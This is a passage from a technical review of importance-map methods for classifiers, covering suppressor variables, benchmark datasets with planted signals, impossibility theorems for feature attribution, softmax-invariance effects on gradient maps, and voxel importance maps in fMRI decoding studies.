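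Whether a map refers to a particular class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM can show what counts towards "malignant", while attention weights aren't specific to any class. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of the class-specific methods over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then went from 0.336, tied for best, to 0.475, the worst apart from the random order. The two methods based only on attention scored 0.407 and 0.413, close to the best averaged map's 0.403. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from using maps for a particular class.

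Patch size can also affect the results of such tests, as can whether they measure confidence in the predicted class or the true class. Poolpol and colleagues list both as known problems but did not vary them, so their study cannot show how much they matter for these scans.

The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, although their deletion scores differed considerably. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had similar scores but produced noticeably different maps of a healthy breast. Earlier research has also shown that maps can change while a classifier's predictions stay the same.

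The network was right only 57% of the time, and Poolpol and colleagues don't know whether the same methods would do best on a more accurate one. They argue that a map should be faithful even to a poor classifier. They are right, because a doctor or programmer may need the map to find out why the classifier makes mistakes.

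## Testing maps against known answers, and what has been proved about them

Researchers who generate their own data know which features carry information about the class, so they can compare maps with a correct answer, which deletion tests don't provide. Other researchers have proved mathematically what whole families of maps can show.

### Signals planted in small images

Wilming and colleagues made 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. As in the earlier 64-feature simulation, the signal was in the two left corners and a distractor was in the two upper corners. Correlated noise covered the whole image. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each data set and computed maps with more than a dozen methods.

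By their definition, a pixel can be important only if its brightness is statistically related to the class, so a map should not highlight the upper right corner, even though the classifier uses that corner to subtract the distractor. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. It is 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

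With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right. Activation patterns and three related methods came close to an AUROC of 1. LIME stayed around 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how many more errors the classifier makes. SHAP and LRP were in between. LRP and permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left corner, which contains only the signal.

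Two of the winners, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, adapt activation patterns to neural networks and are meant to explain single images. But their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the image. This did not hurt their results, because the signal was always in the same place. A doctor would learn little from such a map about what was unusual in one patient.

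### Formulas for one suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what each method does with a single suppressor. The first feature is the class (−1 or 1) plus noise, and the second is only noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

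1 and −c × s₁/s₂.

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the two kinds of noise are uncorrelated. The table uses their formulas with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The SHAP scores are for the input (1, 1). Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, missing values from the whole data set | 0.70 | −0.71 |
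| SHAP, missing values from matching examples | 0.31 | −0.32 |
| Extra error after setting the weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Extra error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern | 0.20 | 0 |

LIME's scores are proportional to the gradient, so they include the suppressor. The same is true of integrated gradients. The paper's formula for them does not follow from its own definition, but the conclusion still holds. The smallest change to the input that would flip the decision also involves the suppressor. Activation patterns and a few other methods, including FIRM, give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with the value of one feature. The methods that give the suppressor zero all use the statistics of the training data as well as the classifier.

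Even SHAP with matching examples, which takes the correlation between the features into account, gives the suppressor a score, because the suppressor helps estimate how much of the first feature is noise. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias. A collider is an effect with two causes, and unrelated causes become related among cases where the effect is the same. Suppose a disease and old age both raise blood pressure. Among patients with the same high reading, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, because age does not explain their reading.

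The simplest deletion test sets a weight to zero. This increases the error even when the weight is the suppressor's, so a deletion test can give a map a higher score for highlighting a feature unrelated to the class.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Most of these methods were designed for networks, so linear data are a limited test. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses one linear and three nonlinear tasks built from T- and L-shaped Tetris pieces. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. In the linear task, images in one class have a T in the upper left, and images in the other have an L in the lower right. The second task, which is multiplicative, uses the same positions, but the shape rescales the background instead of being added to it. In the third, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. In the fourth, a version of XOR, every image contains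 both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether both differ from the background in the same direction.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape helps predict the noise inside it. A classifier can use that pixel to remove some of the noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

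Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on linear classifiers, multilayer networks and convolutional networks. They also scored maps made without the classifier, using two edge filters, random numbers or the image itself. Popular methods often did not score significantly better than the random maps and edge filters. The maps also differed greatly between types of classifier trained on the same task.

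Neither finding proves that the maps misdescribed the classifiers. When the background is smoothed, a map that highlights pixels beside the shape may correctly show what the output depends on. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that two classifiers may use different parts of a shape, so their measures penalise false highlights more than omissions. Independent noise is a fairer test of faithfulness, because no pixel outside the shapes helps the classifier. Even then, a classifier may have learned to respond to chance patterns in its training images, and a faithful map would show this.

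*Feature salience* (2026), which considers photographs with watermarks, concludes that visual salience affects importance maps more than information about the class does. A watermark unrelated to the class can be a suppressor if it covers the object, since a good classifier would correct for it. If salience also drove the maps when the classifier ignored the watermark, that would be a more serious fault than highlighting suppressors.

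### Activation patterns near one input

Activation patterns keep suppressors out of the map of a linear classifier, but a network has no single list of weights to convert. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal, which converts the weights of a local linear fit instead. The computer first uses LIME or a similar method to get a list of weights w for one input. It then takes real training examples, counts those near the input more heavily, and calculates how each feature varies with the fitted score:

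aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ).

The penalty λ stabilises the result when there are few examples nearby.

Their example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A perfect classifier can compute (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The gradient of this score is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 it is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets the same score as x₁. To calculate the pattern, Gjølbye and colleagues use the covariances of the whole data set. The covariance of x₃ with the fitted score is then the variance of d times w₁ − w₂ + w₃, and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0), without the suppressor.

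However, this proof is exact only if the neighbourhood is very wide, and the method is supposed to use examples near the input. Suppose the signals and the distractor all have bell-shaped distributions with a variance of 1, and the examples are weighted by a bell curve with the same variance. The pattern is then proportional to (7, 11, 2), so the suppressor again gets a nonzero score, though a lower one than before. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the features within it become less correlated, and the pattern returns to (1, 2, 1). A wide neighbourhood removes suppressors better, but it may also mix regions where the network behaves differently.

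In the XAI-TRIS tests, PatternLocal matched the planted shapes significantly better than all other methods on the XOR task and for moving shapes on independent noise. On smoothed noise, edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better, because the shapes have sharp edges. In examples with artificial lesions in brain scans, the edge filters failed, and PatternLocal's highlights were closer to the lesions than LIME's.

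Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answers on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital has no known answers to tune them with. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the input, and each feature has to mean roughly the same thing in all of them. The second requirement is reasonable for brain scans aligned to a standard position, but not for holiday photographs, where the same pixel may show a face in one and the sky in another.

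### When a suppressor belongs on the map

Haufe and colleagues argue that every method should have the "statistical association property", meaning it gives importance only to features statistically related to the class. They think most people who use maps assume the methods have it. If a method lacks it, a radiologist might reject a good classifier because its map highlights tissue known to have nothing to do with cancer, or a biologist might spend years on a gene that only helped the classifier cancel noise.

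The opposing view is that a map should describe the classifier, so a map that leaves out a suppressor the classifier uses is unfaithful. This view fits Jacovi and Goldberg's standard and is what Chen and colleagues mean by "true to the model".

The two sides are answering different questions, and Wilming and colleagues themselves define a set of features for each: those that influence the decision and those related to the class. In the heartbeat example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the first set contains both features and the second contains only x₁, so no map can match both sets. The "false positives" in these benchmarks are therefore errors only if someone reads the map as showing which features are related to the class. Haufe and colleagues are right that people often read maps this way, which is a reason to label maps more clearly, but a map that faithfully shows what influences the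 decision is still correct.

Even the question of what a classifier depends on can have two answers. Suppose a classifier exactly subtracts the effect of age on blood pressure. Its output changes if a clerk enters the wrong age, but not when a patient gets older, because their blood pressure also rises and the two changes cancel. Haufe and colleagues use a similar case to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. A map that highlights age is useful to someone checking for data-entry errors, but would mislead someone asking whether older patients get higher scores.

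The statistical association property also causes problems when features interact. If the four XOR inputs are equally common, each feature is 1 in half the cases of either class. Neither feature alone is related to the class, so a map with this property could not highlight either of them, although together they determine the class. *cc-Shapley* likewise argues that scoring each feature by itself is not enough. The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same problem, since each pixel in a shape is brighter and darker equally often in both classes. The answer key for this task counts these pixels as important only because the experimenters put the shapes there. Clark and colleagues write that the key agrees with the earlier definition, but by that definition no pixel would be important.

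A feature could instead be defined as important if it adds information once the other features are known. This would include both XOR features, but also the suppressor, which adds information once x₁ is known. These statistics alone are not enough to distinguish an XOR feature from a suppressor. We also need to know how the data arose, which is why *cc-Shapley* calls for causal context.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

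Even people who care only about the classifier can be misled by a map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline output (or from its average, if there are several baselines). Linear here means that, if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

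The theorem also requires a rich enough class of models. The class must contain models that show whatever behaviour someone wants to detect near the input and follow almost any simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image usually does.

One feature is enough to show the idea. Take the input t = 1, the baseline t = 0 and three functions:

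f(t) = t,

g(t) = 3 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5),

h(t) = 3 − 5t + 6 ReLU(t − 0.5).

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The functions f and g have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises f and lowers g. The functions f and h are identical near the input, yet their scores have opposite signs. The proof extends this to many features by using models that respond to only one of them, so linearity reduces the problem to one dimension. It then changes the function far from the input to give the score any desired value.

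The conclusion applies to any rule for inferring a model's behaviour from a feature's score. Suppose that, for every model whose output rises with a feature, a rule has at least an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Then there are models whose output does not rise but for which the rule gives a false alarm with a probability of 80%, or arbitrarily close to it. In the worst case, the rule does no better than a random guess that ignores the model and reports a rise 80% of the time.

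This result covers the worst case, and real networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average over simple curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is a random number from a standard bell curve. Take n = 2, an input of 1, and two equally likely baselines at ±0.87. The score is then about a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. They give a range of 25% to 50%, but this cannot hold for every baseline they allow, because with a single baseline of 0.8 the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

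Their experiments with trained networks are stronger evidence. They used five tabular data sets and three image data sets, trained ten networks on each, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results may be less damaging than they seem, because the tests concerned single pixels, while people usually look for highlighted regions.

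Such mistakes could matter in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The blank map for XOR at (1, 1) shows that a score of zero does not establish that there is no effect.

Fokkema and colleagues proved a different impossibility result about maps that change smoothly with the input. Imagine a classifier that accepts values below −1 or above 1. The shortest way to be accepted is to lower the value if it is just below 0 and to raise it if it is just above 0. A score that changes smoothly from negative ("lower") to positive ("raise") has to pass through zero, where it would wrongly suggest that changing the feature does not help.

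### Asking the network directly

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because complete and linear methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Nor does it apply to gradients when the question is only about very small changes, because the gradient measures their effect directly. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature many times and running the model on each version.

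They prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than some known rate L. A change in the output then has to extend over a range of feature values, so random tries will eventually find it. Suppose the feature can move by up to δ, and a change of at least ε in the output counts as sensitivity. For one feature, the chance of detecting a sensitive model with n runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

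with no false alarms. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can all change together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could check every combination of pixels in a photograph this way. But a programmer who suspects one particular watermark can change it and run the network again.

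### Adding the same function to every class score

Most maps explain the score of one class, but networks usually convert their class scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone can add the same function g(x) to every class score without affecting the probabilities:

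exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = pᵢ,

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

The factor exp(g) cancels in the first line, but in the second line ∇g is added to the gradient of every class score. Since g can be any function, the map for an image can change in any way. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, subtracting the dog score from all three class scores leaves the probabilities of cat, dog and ship unchanged. But it makes the dog score 0 for every image, so the gradient map for "dog" is blank.

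*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, a large image network. After the alteration, maps based on the class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while maps based on the probabilities did not change. The same fault can occur without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains that a feature may raise all the class scores equally, so that it has a large gradient but no effect on the probabilities.

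The argument does not apply to maps of the probabilities, of the training loss, or of the difference between two class scores. The cat-against-dog weights, for instance, are the same before and after the subtraction. But when a network is very confident, the slopes of its probabilities are almost zero. In the four-pixel example, the dog score is 377 points above the next one, so the dog probability is practically 1 and small changes in brightness barely affect it. Maps of the difference between two class scores avoid both problems, but someone has to choose the second class.

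Maps of class scores often look sensible, even though the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does nothing to control g. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this model. To test the idea on small colour photographs, they added a term to the training loss that made the class scores fit the distribution of the images better. This improved the gradient maps but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the fit worse also made the maps worse. A clear outline of a bird in such a map may therefore show what birds look like in the training data, rather than how the network distinguishes them from other animals.

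The same problem affects deletion tests that measure the drop in a class score. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

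## Voxel importance maps in brain imaging

Brain researchers were making importance maps from neural networks more than a decade before LIME and integrated gradients appeared. They mostly wanted to learn about the brain. Using a map for this means assuming both that the classifier's output depends on the highlighted voxels and that the brain uses the same information as the classifier.

### Weight times average activity

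Polyn and colleagues (2005), in *Category-specific cortical activity precedes retrieval during memory search*, trained a network on scans of people studying pictures of faces, locations and objects. When the same people later recalled the pictures, the activity pattern of a category reappeared several seconds before they named something from it. To map the voxels behind this, they calculated the importance of voxel i for category j as

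impᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × aᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from the voxel to the category's output unit, and aᵢⱼ is the voxel's average activity in the training scans of that category. There is only one such weight because the network had no hidden layer, as Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018) note in *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*. The formula is therefore the same as gradient × input for the category's score, averaged over the scans of that category.

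Researchers usually standardize each voxel first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A negative value then means the voxel is less active than usual. If a voxel has a negative value for faces and a negative weight to the face unit, the product is positive. The voxel does help the network recognise faces, but the map doesn't show that it helps by being less active than usual.

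This sign rule produced a puzzle for Rissman (2008), in *question about importance maps*, a thread on the mailing list of a brain-decoding toolbox. His network distinguished two conditions, A and B, with about 80% accuracy from 16,848 voxels. He expected the importance maps for A and B to be opposites, but they were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95. He gave the numbers for one voxel:

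| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight to the condition's output unit | 0.0283 | −0.0275 |
| Average activity in the condition | 0.5874 | −0.5874 |
| Importance | 0.0166 | 0.0162 |

The voxel's averages for the two conditions must be opposites because its overall average is zero and both conditions have the same number of scans. The weights are nearly opposite because evidence for A is evidence against B. The two sign changes cancel, so the voxel gets almost the same importance for both conditions.

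The identical maps are not wrong, because high activity in this voxel helps the network recognise A and low activity helps it recognise B. Replying to Rissman, Polyn similarly argued that any information that separates two conditions is important for both.

The maps also depend on when the researcher standardizes the data, which is more worrying. Rissman found that the maps did come out roughly opposite if he standardized the whole recording and then discarded the periods of rest. Voxels that respond to the task are then mostly above zero in both conditions. Suppose standardizing this way adds 1 to every value of the example voxel. Its averages become 1.5874 and 0.4126, and its importance becomes 0.0449 for A and −0.0113 for B. But the classifier may not have changed, since adjusting the two output units' biases by 0.0283 and 0.0275 cancels the shift exactly. The importance values change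 because the formula uses zero as its baseline, and standardizing at a different stage changes which level of activity is set to zero.

Norman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, answered Rissman with an amended rule. If the weight and the average are both positive, the importance is their product. If both are negative, the importance is minus their product. If their signs differ, the importance is zero. The example voxel then scores 0.0166 for A and −0.0162 for B, so the maps show whether it helps by being active or quiet. But the amended rule hides voxels that push the output away from the correct category, even though the output depends on them too.

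Rissman also asked why the map should not show the weights alone, since multiplying them by average activity makes the map look more like an ordinary comparison of the two conditions. Norman replied that with three or more categories, a voxel can have a positive weight to a category for which it is less active than usual. A map of the weights alone would show that voxel as helping the network detect the category, when on average it hinders detection.

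Rissman's suspicion is justified for suppressors. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 2, the suppressor's average is zero in both classes, so its importance by the 2005 formula is 2 × 0 = 0. Like an activation pattern, the formula leaves out a voxel that the classifier needs to cancel noise. Norman himself warned against reading such maps as showing where the brain holds information, because an informative voxel can get a small weight for many reasons. For that purpose, he recommended moving a small sphere through the brain, training a classifier on the voxels inside it at each position, and mapping the accuracy.

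### The same voxels for every category

Haxby and colleagues argued in 2001 that responses to different categories of object are spread out and overlap in the ventral temporal lobe, on the underside of the brain. Many researchers believed instead that particular areas of this region specialise in particular kinds of object, such as faces. Haxby's volunteers viewed faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and meaningless patterns.

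Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, tested this claim with a neural network. It classified 83% of new activity patterns correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight categories. They measured how sensitive the network's output was to each voxel and found that largely the same voxels contributed to every category. They concluded that the brain's code is combinatorial, meaning that a category corresponds to a combination of activity across many voxels, and found no evidence of areas devoted to a single category. The network's representations also reflected broader groups of categories that were only implicit in the data.

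The sensitivity result alone is weak evidence for a combinatorial code, because a classifier can depend on the same voxel for every category even if that voxel responds to only one. Suppose a network uses the softmax function to turn three scores into probabilities for face, house and shoe. One voxel responds only to faces, and each unit of its activity adds 1 to the face score. When all three probabilities are 1/3, the slopes of the face, house and shoe probabilities with respect to this voxel's activity are 2/9, −1/9 and −1/9. Low activity in the voxel is evidence for a house or a shoe, so all three probabilities depend on it. The sizes and signs of the slopes could still show that the voxel responds to faces, but a list of the voxels that contribute to each category would not.

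Gotsopoulos and colleagues got similar results with another classifier, a network without hidden layers trained on whole-brain scans from the same experiment. The important voxels lay mainly in visual areas and overlapped heavily between categories. The overlap is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one network. That was a real possibility, because Anderson and Oates found that linear and quadratic SVMs can rely on entirely different features of the same data. But both networks learned to tell categories apart, so a voxel that responds to faces could have mattered to every category in both.

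Leaving a suspected face area out of the analysis is a better test than using an importance map. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Haxby and colleagues could still distinguish faces from other categories after excluding the area most strongly associated with faces. This shows directly that the remaining voxels contained information about faces, but not whether the brain uses that information to recognise a face.

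### A thousand runs of a linear network

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same scans can produce different maps. Gotsopoulos and colleagues trained their network 1,000 times on each of several data sets to see which voxels repeatedly appeared important. One came from 21 volunteers who watched ten-second film clips meant to evoke disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or no particular emotion. Another came from the object experiment, with six volunteers. Both had 28,586 voxels, and the researchers always tested the network on a person whose scans they had left out of training.

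They compared four kinds of map:

- the weights alone;
- the weight times the voxel's activity, following Polyn and colleagues;
- the change in output after removing one voxel;
- layer-wise relevance propagation.

The researchers also trained the network 1,000 times with shuffled labels to find out how large an importance value could be by chance. They counted a voxel as important in a run if its value exceeded a threshold set at the 1% level, and defined its reproducibility as the number of runs in which this happened. About 286 voxels would pass that threshold by chance in a single run, so they used another set of shuffled runs to find the highest reproducibility that could occur by chance.

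They also made three artificial data sets by scrambling the film-clip scans and adding weak signals to chosen voxels. Tests of individual voxels found no effects that would pass a sensible threshold, but the maps recovered the added patterns. Maps of the weights alone marked too many voxels that had no signal. Gotsopoulos and colleagues point out that training sets the weights, so the weights can reflect chance patterns in the training scans. The other three methods also use scans from the person left out of training.

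A classifier can succeed when the separate tests fail because it can combine small shifts across many voxels. In one of the simulations, several patterns covered a tenth of the voxels, about 2,859, and raised their average activity by 0.05. If each voxel has a standard deviation of 1, that shift is hard to detect in any single voxel. But if the noise in the voxels is independent, the average over all 2,859 has a standard deviation of only 0.019, so the same shift is 2.7 standard deviations of the average.

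In the film-clip results, three brain regions were important for sadness in more than 500 runs with all four methods, although the voxels showed almost no difference when tested separately. Gotsopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign of complex interactions between voxels, but a network without hidden layers cannot learn interactions, because it computes each category's score by adding one term per voxel. Many weak signals added together could produce the result instead, and some of these voxels may also be suppressors.

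The lack of a hidden layer also limits the comparison of the four methods. Without one, relevance propagation multiplies every voxel's weight-times-activity product in a scan by the same number, so the scores keep the same proportions as the products. Gotsopoulos and colleagues credit relevance propagation with taking the other voxels into account, but here it does so only through that common factor.

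The study also provides little evidence about whether maps of multilayer networks are reproducible. Without hidden layers, the training loss has no separate valleys where different runs could get stuck, but networks with hidden layers can end up with different internal solutions, like the two XOR networks compared earlier. All 1,000 runs also used the same scans, so a voxel that appears in every run's map may still be missing from the map for a new group of volunteers, or appear there for the wrong reason, as the false spot did in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues.

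The map for disgust included the amygdala, insula and thalamus, deep brain structures that earlier work had linked to emotion. It also included many visual areas. Gotsopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have partly classified what the clips looked like instead of what the volunteers felt. In that case the map could accurately show what the network relied on and still mislead someone looking for emotions in the brain.

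### Similar accuracy, different maps

Networks with several hidden layers can outperform linear classifiers on brain scans, though often by little. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, used scans of 965 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. Each person had performed seven kinds of task, including language, gambling and movement, and the classifier had to identify the task from a map of brain activity. These are the accuracies for the 95 people in the test set:

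| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the average map of each task | 91.3% |
| Linear classifier | 97.4% |
| Linear convolutional network | 95.7% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 99.2% |
| Nonlinear convolutional network | 98.4% |
| The same, with random noise in training | 98.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 98.1% |

The linear convolutional network has the same layers as the nonlinear one but no ReLU, so its class scores are linear in the voxels. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each scan that would most increase the network's error, then trains the network on the altered scan. Here the changes averaged about a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel.

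McClure and colleagues wanted a map to show where activity distinguishes one task from the others. They explain this with artificial images of three classes, A, B and C. Some patches are active in only one class, some in two and some in all three. The correct map for A is A's typical image minus the average of all three. An active patch has the value 1, so the correct map has these values:

| The patch is active in | Value in the map for A |
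|---|---|
| A only | 2/3 |
| A and B | 1/3 |
| A, B and C | 0 |
| B only | −1/3 |
| B and C | −2/3 |

A patch that is active in every class gets zero, although a map of brain activity would show it as clearly as the others. A second test concerns what would have to change to turn an image of A into one of B, and the correct answer is B's typical image minus A's. For the real scans, the researchers approximated the correct answer from each person's own scans, for example by subtracting that person's average over all seven tasks from the map for one task.

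The gradient maps of the nonlinear network with adversarial training matched the answer key best on the real scans, in both tests. Other classifiers with almost the same accuracy had much poorer maps. Simulations did not reliably predict this ranking. Comparing each image with the class averages gave the best maps for A, B and C when the patches stayed in fixed places, but the worst maps in the test of what distinguishes a task on the real scans, where active areas differ from person to person. All the classifiers had perfect accuracy on the artificial images, so accuracy could not have predicted which maps were good there.

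These results are better evidence about which networks rely on sensible patterns than about which maps correctly show what a network relies on. In any of these networks, a gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change in the input. Adversarial training changes the network itself, so that its output depends less on tiny fluctuations and more on the broad differences between tasks. A network trained in the ordinary way might depend on those fluctuations, and a faithful map would then show them and score badly. The answer key also counts a suppressor as an error if its average activity is the same in every task.

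### Faithful maps and familiar maps

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, measured the two qualities separately. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of three data sets. In the first, 44 people moved a finger, a toe or the tongue. In the second, 44 people looked at faces, places, tools or body parts during a memory task. In the third, 58 people felt heat on the forearm or looked at a photograph of a former partner or a friend. The networks' average accuracies on new people were 95.6%, 84.5% and 89.0%, respectively.

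To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels to zero and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. To measure what they call biological plausibility, they compared the maps with the results of a general linear model, the standard analysis that tests every voxel separately. They made this comparison using mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

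| | More faithful in the removal test | Closer to the standard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, gradient × input | Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |

The methods whose maps looked most like established brain maps therefore described the network less well. Thomas and colleagues recommend the methods that describe the network better to researchers who want to understand its decisions. They recommend the methods whose maps look more like established ones to researchers who only use the network to study how mental states relate to brain activity.

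The removal test suits the first group, so the faithfulness result needs some qualification. Setting a voxel to zero has little effect if its value is already close to zero. Gradient × input gives such a voxel a low score, but a gradient map may give it a high one. In the four-pixel image, for example, blackening the two pixels with the largest weights lowers the total by 44, while blackening the two with the largest contributions lowers it by 488.6. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore arise because gradients measure the effect of small changes, while the test removes voxels completely.

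The recommendation of gradient maps for studying the brain is less convincing. If a good map is one that matches the standard analysis, researchers could use that analysis and skip the network. A network is useful mainly when it finds something the separate tests miss, but the comparison counts any such finding against its map. Agreement with known activity is reassuring, as when all the methods highlighted the movement areas of the cortex for tongue movements, but it does not help us decide whether to believe a map that disagrees.

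Thomas and colleagues also repeated the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. DeepLIFT SHAP, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did better than the rest. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had done badly on photographs, so brain researchers cannot simply adopt a ranking of methods from computer vision.

### From the classifier to the brain

Ritchie and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to conclude that the brain represents the information a classifier found, an inference they call the decoder's dictum. By "represents" they mean that the activity carries the information and the brain uses it. Their objection applies even if a map is completely faithful and the classifier works on new people.

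The dictum has a reasonable motivation. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity across many neurons, other neurons must be able to read those patterns. A single neuron could do this by computing something like a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can read the information, perhaps the brain can too. Supporters of this argument usually exclude nonlinear classifiers because they might extract information in a form that no part of the brain could read. By this reasoning, a deep network's success is weaker evidence about the brain than a linear classifier's.

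Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also too good at finding differences. The primary visual cortex has small columns of neurons that respond to lines of a particular tilt. In humans these columns are about 2 millimetres across, while a typical voxel is larger than that on every side, yet classifiers can tell from the voxels which tilt a person is seeing. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

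- each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns for one tilt than for another;
- the preferred tilt may vary with position across the visual field, on a scale that voxels can detect;
- the signal may come from the edges of the striped pattern.

This brain area represents tilt, but a faithful map of the voxels would not show which of these signals the classifier uses.

The region with the highest classifier accuracy is not always the best candidate for where the brain represents a feature. For example, most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet in a study by Seymour and colleagues, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, accuracy was 86% in the primary visual cortex and only 65% in V5/MT+. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that a region lacks the information. In one part of the macaque brain, recordings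 show that single neurons strongly represent the identity of a face, but classifiers could not identify the face from fMRI scans of the same area.

A more promising reply is to check whether the information is related to behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged shapes. Classifiers could detect a shape's category both in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. In the early areas they could do so whether or not the person answered correctly, but in the lateral occipital cortex they could do so only when the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the later area affected the answers, which neither classification accuracy nor an importance map would have revealed.

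Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but not as proof, because an area can contain information that is correlated with what the brain uses but is not itself used. They prefer to start with a psychological theory of how people make judgements and test whether the arrangement of the activity patterns predicts behaviour in detail. For example, people should classify an object faster if its activity pattern lies further from the boundary between two categories. Two studies using linear classifiers found this relationship, one with fMRI and the other with magnetic recordings of brain activity.

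Predicting reaction times from distances is a stricter test than accuracy, but it partly shares the same weakness. If the patterns in two areas vary together, the distances in both could predict reaction times even if the brain used only one of them. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that the existing results are enough.

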